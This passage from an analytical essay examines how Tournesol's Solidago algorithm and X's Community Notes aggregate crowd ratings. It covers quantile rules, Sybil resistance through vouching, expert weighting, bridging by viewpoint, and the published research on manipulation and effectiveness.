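| Regularised 80% quantile, as printed | 35 | 37 |

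B comes first under every rule except the mean. A would pass the threshold easily under the printed formula, but it falls far short under the 20% quantile.

When raters have full voting rights, the regularised rules depend only on the number of approvers, whose score for the video is above about 0.2, and objectors, whose score is below it. Under the regularised median, a video needs three approvers, plus one more for every objector. Under the regularised 20% quantile, it needs nine approvers, plus four more for every objector. With 100 raters, a video therefore needs 52 approvers under the median and 82 under the 20% quantile.

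This count makes the earlier steps look less neutral. Video B's ten raters all give it 0.4, so they all approve. Suppose Solidago had assumed a larger share of bad videos and the shift had lowered every score by 0.2. Each rater's score would then be 0.2, the published score would drop to 19.6, and Tournesol would stop recommending the video, even though none of the raters had changed their mind.

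The low quantile is least attractive when the objectors are wrong. Imagine an accurate video about a vaccine that 75 raters put at +1 and 25 put at −1. The regularised median gives it 71. Under the regularised 20% quantile, the 25 objectors pull down with a force of 25 and the 75 approvers pull up with 18.75, so the video gets −53, even if the objectors simply dislike vaccines. The same rule lets a quarter of the raters stop a popular video that is misleading. The rule treats both cases the same way, and how often each occurs depends on who the raters are.

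### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two results in voting theory, one by Arrow and one by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, show that there are limits to how far a better rule could avoid these awkward choices, though the limits apply less widely than people sometimes suppose.

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is about rules that combine everyone's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet three modest conditions. It should work for any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking should too. The collective order of A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B, not on what they think of C. Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all three conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking always follows one person's strict preferences.

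Majority voting can fail to produce a top video. If one person ranks three videos A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Tournesol's published scores cannot form a cycle like this, because numbers have an order. Arrow's theorem assumes that people supply only rankings. If raters supplied scores on a common scale, those scores could be averaged, and the result would have all of Arrow's properties. But Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each person's scores can be stretched and shifted freely without changing their meaning, which is how Mehestan treats them at the start.

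Solidago gives up Arrow's requirement that the ranking of A and B depend only on how raters compare those two. Suppose one rater puts A ahead of B by 1 point, and another puts B ahead of A by 1.2. Averaging their scores puts B in front. Now suppose the first rater compares many other videos, and her gaps are half as wide as everybody else's. Mehestan doubles her scores, so her gap between A and B becomes 2 and A overtakes B, although neither rater has changed her mind about A or B. This is a defect by Arrow's standard, but it seems a sensible way to learn what a rater means by her slider.

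The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that some voter will sometimes do better by misreporting what she wants. It applies to any rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners without using chance, provided that voters may have any preferences and no single voter always gets her way. Gibbard's version covers every kind of ballot, so replacing rankings with sliders doesn't solve the problem.

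Honest voting is still possible when people's aims are limited. Suppose a rater cares about only one video and wants its combined score to be as close as possible to her own. Under the regularised median or quantile, she has no reason to exaggerate. If the result is below her score, her rating already pulls it up as strongly as it can, and claiming +50 adds nothing. If the result is above her score, the same holds in the other direction. Hoang and colleagues meant something like this when they called the 2021 algorithm approximately "strategyproof", which they define as making it in contributors' interest to report their true preferences.

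But space for recommendations is limited, and a rater may care more about which video comes first than about any particular score. If one of A's admirers thinks B is worth 0.4 but pretends it is terrible, B's score under the regularised 20% quantile falls from 24 to 12, and Tournesol stops recommending it. Under the regularised median, the same lie would leave B at 37. The quantile rule, which protects viewers from divisive videos, therefore also gives raters more power to push down a rival video. However, she would have to lie through comparisons, which also affect her scores for other videos and perhaps her place on the common scale, so the lie might have side effects she did not intend.

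Neither theorem implies that all aggregation rules are equally bad or that a crowd's ranking is meaningless. One hostile rater in ten can push B's mean below zero but doesn't move its regularised median, and Arrow's theorem doesn't change that. The worst danger, which neither theorem describes, is that most of a ranking's data comes from malicious sources. Hoang and colleagues cite other impossibility results to argue that no algorithm can protect the ranking in that case.

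### Whose dissatisfaction matters

No rule can satisfy everybody, so each setting determines whose dissatisfaction matters. The quantile determines how many approvers it takes to offset one objector: one at 50%, four at 20% and nine at 10%. The position of zero matters most to people who make decent but unremarkable videos, because it determines whether a lukewarm rating counts as approval.

Raising the constant L helps small audiences but puts other people at greater risk from manipulation. Suppose that only six people on Tournesol know enough about harpsichords to judge the lesson on replacing strings, and all six think it should be widely recommended. Under the regularised 20% quantile with L at 0.1, the lesson scores 15 and isn't recommended, however good it is. Doubling L to 0.2 would raise its score to 29, which is enough to qualify. But it would also reduce the number of approvers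 that any video needs from nine to five, so someone promoting a miracle cure would need only five fully trusted accounts.

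## Whose judgements count?

The seller of a miracle cure would need several fully trusted accounts, and anybody can open an account on Tournesol. If every account counted equally, one person with a script and a free email service could outvote all the honest raters. Computer scientists call the use of many fake accounts to gain influence a Sybil attack. Hoang and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed more than five billion fake accounts in 2019.

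Unlike a state running an election, an open website has no register of voters, so it must work out which accounts belong to different people before it can treat those people equally. Any test it uses will also exclude some real people, or at least reduce their influence.

### Email addresses and vouching

In 2021 Tournesol's founders knew of no reliable way to prove, on a large scale, that each account belonged to a different person, so they settled for email addresses. The project keeps a manual list of domains where it would be hard to create many fake accounts, including those of EPFL, the World Health Organization and Reporters Without Borders. The list excludes Gmail, as well as personal domains, because the owner of a personal domain can create any number of addresses.

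Hoang and colleagues conceded that this "excludes most potential contributors". If the nurse who restores harpsichords signs up with a Gmail address, Tournesol has no evidence that she is one person with one account. In the 2021 version, she would have received personal recommendations, but her ratings would not have affected the public scores.

Vouching gives people like her another way in. Any user can vouch that another account belongs to a human being who has no other account on the site. Solidago turns these vouches into trust scores between 0 and 1 with an algorithm called LipschiTrust. An account with a trusted email address starts at 0.8, and any other account starts at 0. The software then calculates

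trust = starting trust + 0.8 × sum over vouchers of (voucher's trust / (5 + number of people they vouch for))

and caps the result at 1. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person therefore passes on 0.8 × 1/6, or about 0.13. If she vouches for five people, each gets 0.08. The 5 in the formula works like five imaginary people for whom she also vouches, so a second vouch reduces the value of her first only from 0.13 to 0.11 instead of halving it. Her own trust does not fall. The nurse would need eight fully trusted friends, each vouching for nobody else, to become fully trusted herself.

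People can vouch for each other in circles, so the software repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. A thousand fake accounts that vouch only for each other start at zero and stay there. They can gain trust only if someone outside their circle vouches for them.

The Solidago paper proves a limit on how much any one user's vouches can change the trust scores. With the default settings, a corrupt insider with a trust score of 1 can hand out less than 0.8 in total, however many fake accounts she vouches for. If those accounts vouch for each other, they can pass on at most 0.8 of what they received, then 0.8 of that, and so on. The total is therefore less than

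0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

Together, the insider and any number of fakes have less than 5 units of trust.

This limit applies to each insider, so it offers little protection if an attacker takes over a trusted domain. Every address created there would start with 0.8 units of trust, so a thousand would have 800 before any vouching took place. The security of the whole system therefore depends heavily on the handmade list.

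### From trust to voting rights

Solidago bases voting rights, the weights that raters' judgements carry, on trust scores, but gives every rater of a video a minimum voting right. Otherwise, newcomers without a trusted address would have no weight and little reason to contribute. The minimum is set as high as possible, up to 1, provided that the extra weight it adds on that video does not exceed 2 plus a tenth of the raters' combined trust. Private ratings count half as much as public ones.

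Suppose 10 fully trusted raters and 100 unknown accounts rate a video publicly. The trusted raters have a combined trust of 10, so the software can assign 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 units of extra weight. Each unknown account gets 0.03, so the 100 together have a weight of 3, compared with 10 for the trusted raters. Ten thousand unknown accounts would also have a total weight of 3. If a video had only two raters, both unknown, each would get a full voting right of 1.

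Real newcomers can therefore make a difference on videos that few others have rated. On popular videos, the rule dilutes their votes along with the fake ones, because it cannot tell whether a hundred Gmail addresses belong to a hundred nurses or to one person.

These rules make it hard for fake accounts to promote a video, because under the regularised 20% quantile a full voting right pushes a score up with a force of only 0.25, but down with a force of 1. Unknown accounts acting alone have a combined weight of 2, which gets a video to a published score of 5, far below the threshold of 20. A corrupt insider and her fakes could have a weight of almost 7.5, from 5 units of trust and 2.5 of extra weight. That would get the video to about 18, just short of the threshold, but two such insiders working together would pass it.

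Sabotage is much easier than promotion. If ten fully trusted raters all put a video at +1, it scores 24 and Tournesol recommends it. If 100 unknown accounts then rate it badly, they pull it down with a force of 3 against the trusted raters' 2.5, and the score falls to −5. Nine fully trusted approvers are enough for a recommendation if nobody objects, but a video would need 27 to stay recommended against any number of hostile unknown accounts. Under the regularised median, the attacked video would still score 57. The minimum voting right and the low quantile each seem reasonable alone, but together they let unknown accounts block recommendations, even though those accounts could never get a video recommended.

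The Solidago paper also tests the software on synthetic data, with 30 users, 50 items and 100 runs, so the researchers knew each item's true score and could check how closely the software recovered it. Tighter limits on each user's influence make the scores harder to attack but less accurate, because they also hold back honest users. Thirty raters is a reasonable model of a single Tournesol video, but simulated attackers use only the tactics a programmer has thought of. The trade-off between security and accuracy should ease as a platform grows, and in 2021 Hoang and colleagues planned to relax the limits as more contributors joined.

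### Real people who rate strategically

A rater with one genuine account can still rate strategically, by giving false ratings to change the result. Tournesol's main defence is a principle that Hoang and colleagues call "one voter, one unit force". It removes the reward for exaggerating if a rater only wants to bring one video's score closer to her own.

The founders acknowledge that the theorem behind this defence does not quite apply to Tournesol, partly because it assumes people report each score separately, whereas every comparison involves two videos. A rater who wants to promote a friend's lecture has to rank it above another video, and may lower that video's score even though she has nothing against it.

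The principle also limits a rater's influence on each video, but not how many videos she rates. Everyone in an election gets the same ballot paper, but on Tournesol someone with free evenings can influence 5,000 videos while someone with small children influences ten.

Groups can also coordinate. Nine colleagues with addresses at one trusted university could get their department's lecture recommended, with a score of 22. Each would start with a trust score of 0.8, and the minimum voting right would raise them all to 1. They would be nine real people with one account each, and might sincerely admire the lecture, so neither LipschiTrust nor the limit on force would stop them.

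A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Tournesol YouTube and AI risk* proposed a "dispute" button. If enough people disputed a rating, the system would ignore that rater's data or reduce her weight until she explained herself. This would catch some careless raters, but a majority could use it to silence a minority. People could also press the button from fake accounts, so the designers would still have to decide whose disputes counted. In reply, someone from the project suggested requiring a written comment from anyone who claimed the highest level of confidence in a judgement.

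### Who takes part

By September 2024, Tournesol had over 10,000 users, who had made 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, according to the Solidago paper. That is an average of at most 19 comparisons per user. Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons.

In the most recent figures, from May 2026, the Tournesol Association listed 1,707 users of the Firefox version of the browser extension, 11% fewer than in October 2025. This is a poor measure of how many people rate videos, since it leaves out Chrome and people can install the extension just to see recommendations. But nothing in it suggests that Tournesol has overcome its shortage of data.

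In the data from May 2021, a few people had provided most of the ratings and the majority had provided very few, so the average number of comparisons per user does not describe a typical user. Hoang and colleagues argued that the limit on force prevented the most active from having "an uncontrollable influence". This is right for any one video, although the 2021 algorithm did give more influence to people who compared that video repeatedly. They got half of their maximum influence on its score after three comparisons and three quarters after nine. But the most active raters also largely decide which videos get a score at all, and the current software uses active contributors as the reference for everyone else's scale.

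The founders expected young, technically minded men to be over-represented. This is plausible given a survey cited in Hoang's *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), which found that 88% of viewers of a selection of German science channels on YouTube were male, and most were between 13 and 24. The survey did not cover Tournesol's raters, but Hoang makes science videos, so Tournesol may well have recruited from a similar audience. VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* adds that people with a cause to promote have more reason to sign up, and that others may never hear of the site or lack a suitable computer.

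An unbalanced group of raters distorts the ranking only if the missing people would have judged differently. Men and women may largely agree about a video on recognising a stroke, but a crowd of young men could easily underrate a good video on the menopause. VentureBeat mentions research on a popular set of film ratings, more of which came from men than from women. An algorithm trained on those ratings gave women less relevant suggestions. That system predicted personal taste, so the finding may not fully apply to judgements about what everyone should see.

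Asking for less effort might bring in more people. *The Benefits of Diversity* finds that combining quick direct ratings with comparisons can rank items better than either alone for the same total effort, when the order of the top items matters most and the system steers comparisons towards those items. A site could therefore let casual visitors give quick ratings and ask enthusiasts to compare the best videos. However, quick ratings would lose some of the deliberation that Tournesol's founders hoped comparisons would encourage.

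### Extra weight for experts

Tournesol began as a project for experts. Hoang argued in a 2020 article that plenty of good science videos already exist, and that the bottleneck is getting people to see them. YouTube's recommendations produce about 70% of views, so he wanted experts to identify the best videos and YouTube to promote them heavily.

As an example, he describes a video that 39 French science YouTubers released together on 14 March 2020, urging people to keep their distance and stay at home if possible. It got about half a million views. Hoang, who took part in the project, estimated that it might have saved around 10 lives, and that 10 million views might have saved hundreds, but he warns that the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. The example is better evidence that ranking is important than that it should be left to experts.

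At the time, Hoang planned to treat anyone with a verified email address at a trusted institution, such as a university, health agency or charity, as an expert. The email check was thus meant to show both that an account belonged to one person and that this person was an expert. An EPFL address is decent evidence of the first, but weak evidence that someone understands vaccines. A retired doctor with a Gmail address would fail both tests. By 2021 Hoang and colleagues were treating expertise as a separate question, and suggested giving experts more voting rights on technical topics where misconceptions are widespread, especially for judgements of reliability.

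They connected this idea to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. A majority of 101 such voters will be right about 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So on a subject where most people believe a myth, a larger crowd is more likely than a smaller one to endorse it.

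Nitzan and Paroush worked out in 1982 how to weight independent voters of unequal ability. If p is a voter's chance of being right, the best weight is proportional to

log(p / (1 − p))

An expert who is right 90% of the time should then count about 5.4 times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time, so she can outvote five such people but not six.

This could allow the accurate vaccine video that 75 raters liked and 25 objectors blocked to qualify. If 20 of the 75 were doctors with a voting right of 5.4 each, the approvers would have a combined weight of 163. They need a little over four times the objectors' weight of 25, so the video would qualify.

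However, those doctors could each move a score by much more than the 0.1 that Solidago allows, and their accounts would be more valuable to a hacker. The software could keep its limit by leaving experts at 1 and reducing everyone else to about 0.19. A video without expert raters would then need 45 approvers instead of nine, which is a lot for a site where the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons.

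The jury theorem also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a vaccine video is accurate. Whether the video should be widely recommended is only partly such a question. A neurologist can tell whether the stroke video is correct, but she can't tell from her training whether it deserves more attention than a video on tenants' rights. Hoang himself writes that full agreement on what is important is "likely hopeless", and that people will probably have to vote on it.

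The theorem assumes independent errors as well. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks may share the same mistakes, so twenty of them provide less evidence than the formula assumes. The objection also applies to the public, since people who watched the same misleading video share mistakes too.

In practice, it is hard to decide who is an expert on what. Tournesol asks contributors to report their own degrees, so giving experts extra weight would reward people for inventing them. Even if the project checked degrees, it would have to match them to videos, and a video on compulsory vaccination is about politics as well as medicine. Extra weight for experts seems defensible for the criterion "reliable and not misleading", if someone can verify the expertise. It is much harder to defend for the default question, where the same slider records opinions about both facts and values.

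### Extra weight for under-represented groups

Hoang and colleagues also considered giving stronger voting rights to people from communities that are under-represented among the raters. Opinion pollsters do something similar when their sample contains too few young people or women. If a video has 90 male and 10 female raters, each woman's rating must count nine times as much as each man's for the two groups to have an equal say.

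The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on ten people. By the usual statistical formula, the weighted crowd of 100 is only as informative as an evenly weighted crowd of 36. The correction also makes the result less secure, because people report their own sex and age, and an attacker could gain nine times the influence by ticking a different box.

Weighting also cannot make the ten women typical of women in general. They chose to join a site about recommendation algorithms, and may have more in common with the 90 men than with most women who use YouTube. Pollsters have this problem too, but they can at least choose whom to approach. Somebody also has to decide which groups to balance. Correcting for sex might worsen an imbalance in age, religion or political views, and correcting for all of these at once would give some people very large weights.

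Experts should get extra weight if the ratings are meant to find the right answer, and under-represented groups should get it if the ratings are meant to give everyone an equal say. The two proposals can conflict, since a community with few members on Tournesol may also have few people with advanced degrees. Solidago's voting rights include neither correction. VentureBeat reported that the project planned to show separately how groups such as journalists and subject specialists had voted. This would reveal disagreements between groups without giving any of them extra weight, though somebody would still have to verify who belonged to each.

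### When the people affected are on a list

Tournesol's design drew partly on *WeBuildAI* (2019), a project that faced a much easier version of this problem. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh food charity that matches donated food with organisations that can use it. The people concerned were the donors, the volunteers who delivered the food, the receiving organisations and the charity's staff. The researchers could identify all four groups and recruit from each.

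Participants compared pairs of possible recipients for a donation. The software used their answers to build a model of each person's priorities, then combined the models' rankings to recommend where each donation should go. Participants also helped decide how much weight each group should have. Fake accounts posed little threat, because an attacker would have had to make up an organisation, such as a soup kitchen, that the charity's staff had never visited. The researchers could also tell who was missing from the participants.

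A video platform cannot draw up such a list, because a misleading video about vaccines can harm people who have never used the site. Hoang and colleagues note that participants in WeBuildAI, who had helped to build the system, said the process had improved their ethical judgement and increased their trust in it. If YouTube adopted Tournesol's scores, however, most of the viewers whose feeds changed would never have rated a video. Whether raters may speak for those viewers is a separate question from how accurately the software counts their votes.

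## Should agreement across political divides count for more?

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, balances its raters without asking them about themselves. It infers from past ratings which people usually disagree, and gives extra credit to notes that both sides approve of, a method called bridging.

Contributors to X's Community Notes rate one another's notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X's help page says a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the system's makers say that many people did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading, and that a label is unlikely to inform people who think it is biased.

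### Separating helpfulness from viewpoint

The software counts the three answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each rating with the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings at once. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, puts the scale at roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, with a new fit every hour.

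The software calculates raters' viewpoint numbers from their ratings, without any record of who is left-wing, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar numbers. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) point out in *Two Fault Lines* that collaborative filtering uses the same kind of formula to find items that suit a particular user. Community Notes instead uses the product of the viewpoint numbers to set partisan approval aside, and judges the note mainly on iₙ.

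Suppose a politician claims that crime in a city has doubled. Note A gives police figures showing a fall and calls the politician a habitual liar. Note B gives only the figures. The same 100 people rate each note helpful or not helpful. Eighty are on the left, with a viewpoint of +1, and 20 are on the right, with a viewpoint of −1. The overall mean is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient.

| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Total | Note's own term | Note's viewpoint |
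|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the prediction should be 0.9 for raters on the left and 0.1 for raters on the right, so 0.2 + i + f = 0.9 and 0.2 + i − f = 0.1. These give i = 0.3 and f = 0.4. According to Laprevotte, X's main scorer requires a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. X would therefore show note B and not note A, even though four more people approved of A.

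In this simplified case, the note's term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the overall mean, so the 20 raters on the right together count as much as the 80 on the left. Both notes would fail under Tournesol's low quantile, which does not depend on who objects, because more than a fifth of the raters oppose each one. Bridging can also pass a note that lacks a majority on one side. With enough ratings, a note could pass with the approval of everyone on the left and a quarter of the right.

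### Why a good note may need more ratings

The software also penalises large values, to keep a few ratings from having too much influence. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note whose real ratings average 0.5 above what the other terms predict needs 36 of them to reach 0.40. With 20 such ratings, it gets only 0.35.

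The penalty on a note's own term is five times as heavy as the penalty on viewpoints, so the fit tends to attribute a note's support to viewpoint when either could explain it. Oddly, this means an approving rating can lower a note's score. Suppose a rater is so lenient, or so close to the note's viewpoint, that the model already predicts 0.7 for her. Her "helpful" rating then adds only 0.3, below the average of 0.40 the note needs.

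A note that passes these tests and some minimum requirements enters a short preview before X shows it to everyone. Its status can still change until two weeks after it was created. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that many notes disappear after being displayed, as later ratings become more polarised. X runs other scorers alongside the main one. Since November 2025 these have included a "Gaussian scorer", which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main scorer has first assessed them.

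### Effects and delays

Notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45–62% across three studies that Laprevotte cites. The notes that X shows also seem mostly accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. In a 2024 study he cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes on that subject to be accurate.

But notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, and Laprevotte cites research finding that about 80% of a post's engagement happens before its note becomes visible. If reshares follow the same timetable, notes that halve the remaining reshares prevent only about a tenth of the total. This may help explain why a study of the programme's gradual roll-out found only a limited reduction in overall engagement with misinformation.

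Most notes never appear. Laprevotte puts the share that X publishes at 9%, and Andreou and Sirivianos put it at 10.85% after leaving out notes with very few ratings.

Disagreement is only part of the reason notes go unpublished. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement of the main scorer except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Many would never get those ratings, because people stop rating a note once its post is old. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from established raters after their first day.

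Small language communities have the same problem. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.8% of the notes written in Greek. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%, slightly above the overall rate.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger, on eight measures, than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already published. In a replay of ten months of data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. When X asked randomly selected people for their verdicts, 85.8% were favourable for the added notes, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published. So X is holding back many notes that people like nearly as much as the ones it shows. However, when both systems published a note, Laprevotte's rule was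 typically only 0.9 hours faster.

### Pretending to be the other side

Bridging makes some attacks harder. If an attacker uses ten more left-wing accounts to approve note A in the example above, the note's term rises only from 0.30 to 0.31. But if the attacker first gives the ten accounts a right-wing rating history, their votes raise approval on the right from 2 in 20 to 12 in 30. The note's term then rises to 0.45, and the note passes.

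In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) study this kind of feigned agreement. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, who helped to build Community Notes, is a co-author. The paper mentions several defences that X adds to the basic model, including a waiting period to collect more ratings on notes about to pass, and software that looks for cliques of accounts that rate together.

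Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, as on Tournesol. In Laprevotte's tests of the current system, one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five working together could promote only 4.0%. His own rule would reduce the first figure to 5.6% but raise the second to 17.7%. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes of its choice. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports real attempts, in which Telegram channels urged subscribers to rate particular notes unhelpful, and one note then lost its public status.

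### Meta, TikTok and AI writers

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce community notes. Meta uses X's open-source algorithm for the notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. TikTok and YouTube have tested similar features. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, Meta had reportedly admitted more than 250,000 contributors and TikTok claimed 80,000 qualified users. The comment criticises both companies for not releasing data like X's, because outsiders cannot check how much these people contribute.

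In March 2026 the Oversight Board published an opinion on Meta's plans to expand the programme abroad, with safeguards for countries with repressive governments. According to Laprevotte, the opinion found that Meta published only 6% of proposed notes and concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand. On its *Community Notes* page, Meta nevertheless announces tests in 16 Latin American countries. It says it will consider publishing notes and dropping its fact-checkers there once it is confident that the product works. In *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed the American notes on the 2026 midterm elections and concluded that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

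X has let outsiders submit notes written by their own AI systems since July 2025. By that November, eight bots were contributing about 10% of notes, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Human raters still decide which notes appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found that raters of every political leaning rated AI-written notes higher than human-written ones. The advantage was largest on text-only posts, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

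The difference may be partly because human authors take sides. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71% of notes fall on their author's side of the main political divide, compared with the 50% expected by chance. AI writers can produce many more notes, but this doesn't ease the shortage of ratings and may worsen it by spreading the same raters over more notes.

Even unpublished notes can do harm. CJR describes a draft note that wrongly said MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

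### From notes to posts

In June 2025, X began testing the method on posts. Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) reported that the company would start with a very small group of Community Notes users in the United States. X chose some participants because their past ratings indicated a range of viewpoints, and the rest at random. When a post's early likes seemed to come from people with different views, X asked participants what they thought of it. According to Engadget's *X tests... centrism*, the answers they could choose from included "it makes a meaningful point", "it's funny" and "it doesn't interest me".

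X planned to use the answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that ratings might one day "help spotlight" such posts, but would not affect a post's reach for now. *X is changing Community Notes to show posts liked by users* (2025) reports that on 24 July the Community Notes account announced labels for posts that a "very basic" first version of the algorithm had picked out. Only people in the pilot could see the labels.

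Coleman told Axios that the project had "potential to change the world". The coverage, from the summer of 2025, gives no results, so there is little evidence for or against that claim. Researchers including Thorburn, De and Duskin (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, have independently tested bridging in feeds.

Posts are a harder case than notes because the raters answer a different question. Raters who mark a note "helpful" are at least judging whether the correction does its job. A post that both sides like may be true and important, or it may just be a pleasant picture of an animal.

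### The charge of centrism

The common complaint that bridging favours the political centre, made in Engadget's headline, is only partly right for notes. If all 100 raters in the example found a mild note "somewhat helpful", its term would be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and X would not show it. A blunt note saying that a cryptocurrency giveaway is a scam can pass easily, because people on both sides dislike fraud.

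The publication rates that Andreou and Sirivianos calculated fit this. X published 27.2% of notes on scams and 21.7% of notes on AI and technology, but 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. On the most divisive subjects, most notes go unpublished, whether or not their writers are centrists.

The charge is more serious when a platform uses bridging to order a feed. If X withholds a note, the post stays where it was, but moving divisive posts down a feed moves other posts up. If such a feed had existed in 1905, a post demanding votes for women would have ranked below posts about the weather until the suffragettes had persuaded many of their opponents. Ranking by engagement is not neutral either, since it favours people who are good at provoking others. An operator can limit the damage by giving bridging a small weight among other measures, but this would also reduce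 the benefit, and the bias against unpopular causes would remain.

### True notes that one side rejects

Bridging can also keep accurate notes from being published. Suppose everyone on the left and a tenth of the right approve an accurate note about vaccines. In the simplified model, the note's term is 0.35, so X would not publish it. The explainer *Community Notes by X* objects that the system treats agreement between left and right as a proxy for quality. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers have long warned that the system works best on topics that already have broad consensus. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study of 13 countries by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), which found that Community Notes systematically under-moderates polarising content around elections, when corrections might matter most.

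The system can also discourage raters from rating such a note helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that if a note's term falls below −0.05, X can classify it as "not helpful", which may count against the people who rated it helpful. Truong and colleagues describe a filter that removes raters whose judgements consistently differ from the final decisions. The filter keeps out careless and malicious raters, but it also gives honest ones a reason to guess what the consensus will be.

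Defenders can reply that a correction is useful only if people believe it. A note that the right rejects as propaganda may do little for the people it is meant to inform, and a few such notes could make them distrust the whole system. Defenders can also reply that the lack of a note isn't meant to show that a post is true. This reply is weaker, because readers may draw that conclusion anyway. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings look more accurate.

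Requiring agreement across political divides seems reasonable for a label that depends on trust from both sides, as long as the platform has other ways to deal with falsehoods that one side believes. The requirement is a poor reason to get rid of fact-checkers, who could cover some of the cases it leaves out.

### One line of division

The formula gives each person a single viewpoint number, so it can represent only one way in which people disagree. For example, one left-wing rater may trust public health agencies while another thinks they are corrupt. If both approve a note about a vaccine, it has won approval across a real disagreement. But if they have the same viewpoint number, the formula treats them as like-minded and gives the note no extra credit.

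Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by fitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint numbers for each rater and each note. The first line broadly matched the left-right divide, and they tentatively interpret the second as trust in institutions. In a separate test on 55.7 million ratings, the second line reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. A second line learned without any notes on COVID or Ukraine also helped to predict ratings of notes on those subjects, so it reflects more than a note's topic.

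They then looked at heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically. X had published 71.5% of those that were also near the middle of the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle.

Adding a second line would not automatically release these notes, because their own terms were low with one line and with two, and would still fall short of 0.40. Some of the notes may just be less helpful. X would also have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides or only one. If it had to bridge both, even fewer notes would appear. If either were enough, more would appear, including some that sharply split people who trust institutions from people who don't. X says in its documentation that it uses one line "to avoid overfitting", which means mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and that it expects to add more as the data grow.

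### What bridging can claim about neutrality

Bridging is neutral in one sense. Every prediction and every note's term would stay the same if you swapped the labels "left" and "right" and so changed the sign of every viewpoint number. No employee of X has to decide which side is right about a particular note, and outsiders can check the calculation because X publishes its code and data. This is an advantage over a ranking that depends on guidelines the company writes.

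Giving more weight to agreement across political divides does not make the system neutral about which disagreements matter. A note gets credit for bridging the main divide among the people who rate notes, and a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. Their main divide may not be the most important one in Greece or in an argument between tenants and landlords. A note also doesn't need the approval of people who fit on neither side of that divide, such as a religious minority that disagrees with both main camps.

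A formula that treats both sides identically can also show fewer corrections of the side that is less willing to accept them. Suppose each side makes the same number of false claims, and 90% of raters on the opposing side approve each accurate correction. On one side, half of the raters also approve corrections of their own politicians, while on the other side only a fifth do. Corrections of the first side then score (0.9 + 0.5)/2 − 0.2 = 0.5, and X shows them. Corrections of the second side score (0.9 + 0.2)/2 − 0.2 = 0.35, and X hides them.

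## Does ranking by crowd judgement give people better feeds?

A careful aggregation rule is useful only if raters can tell good content from bad. Even if they can, viewers may dislike the resulting feed, or enjoy it and be no better off. Researchers have mostly tested these possibilities one at a time, and seldom on a feed ranked by a real crowd.

### How well crowds judge news

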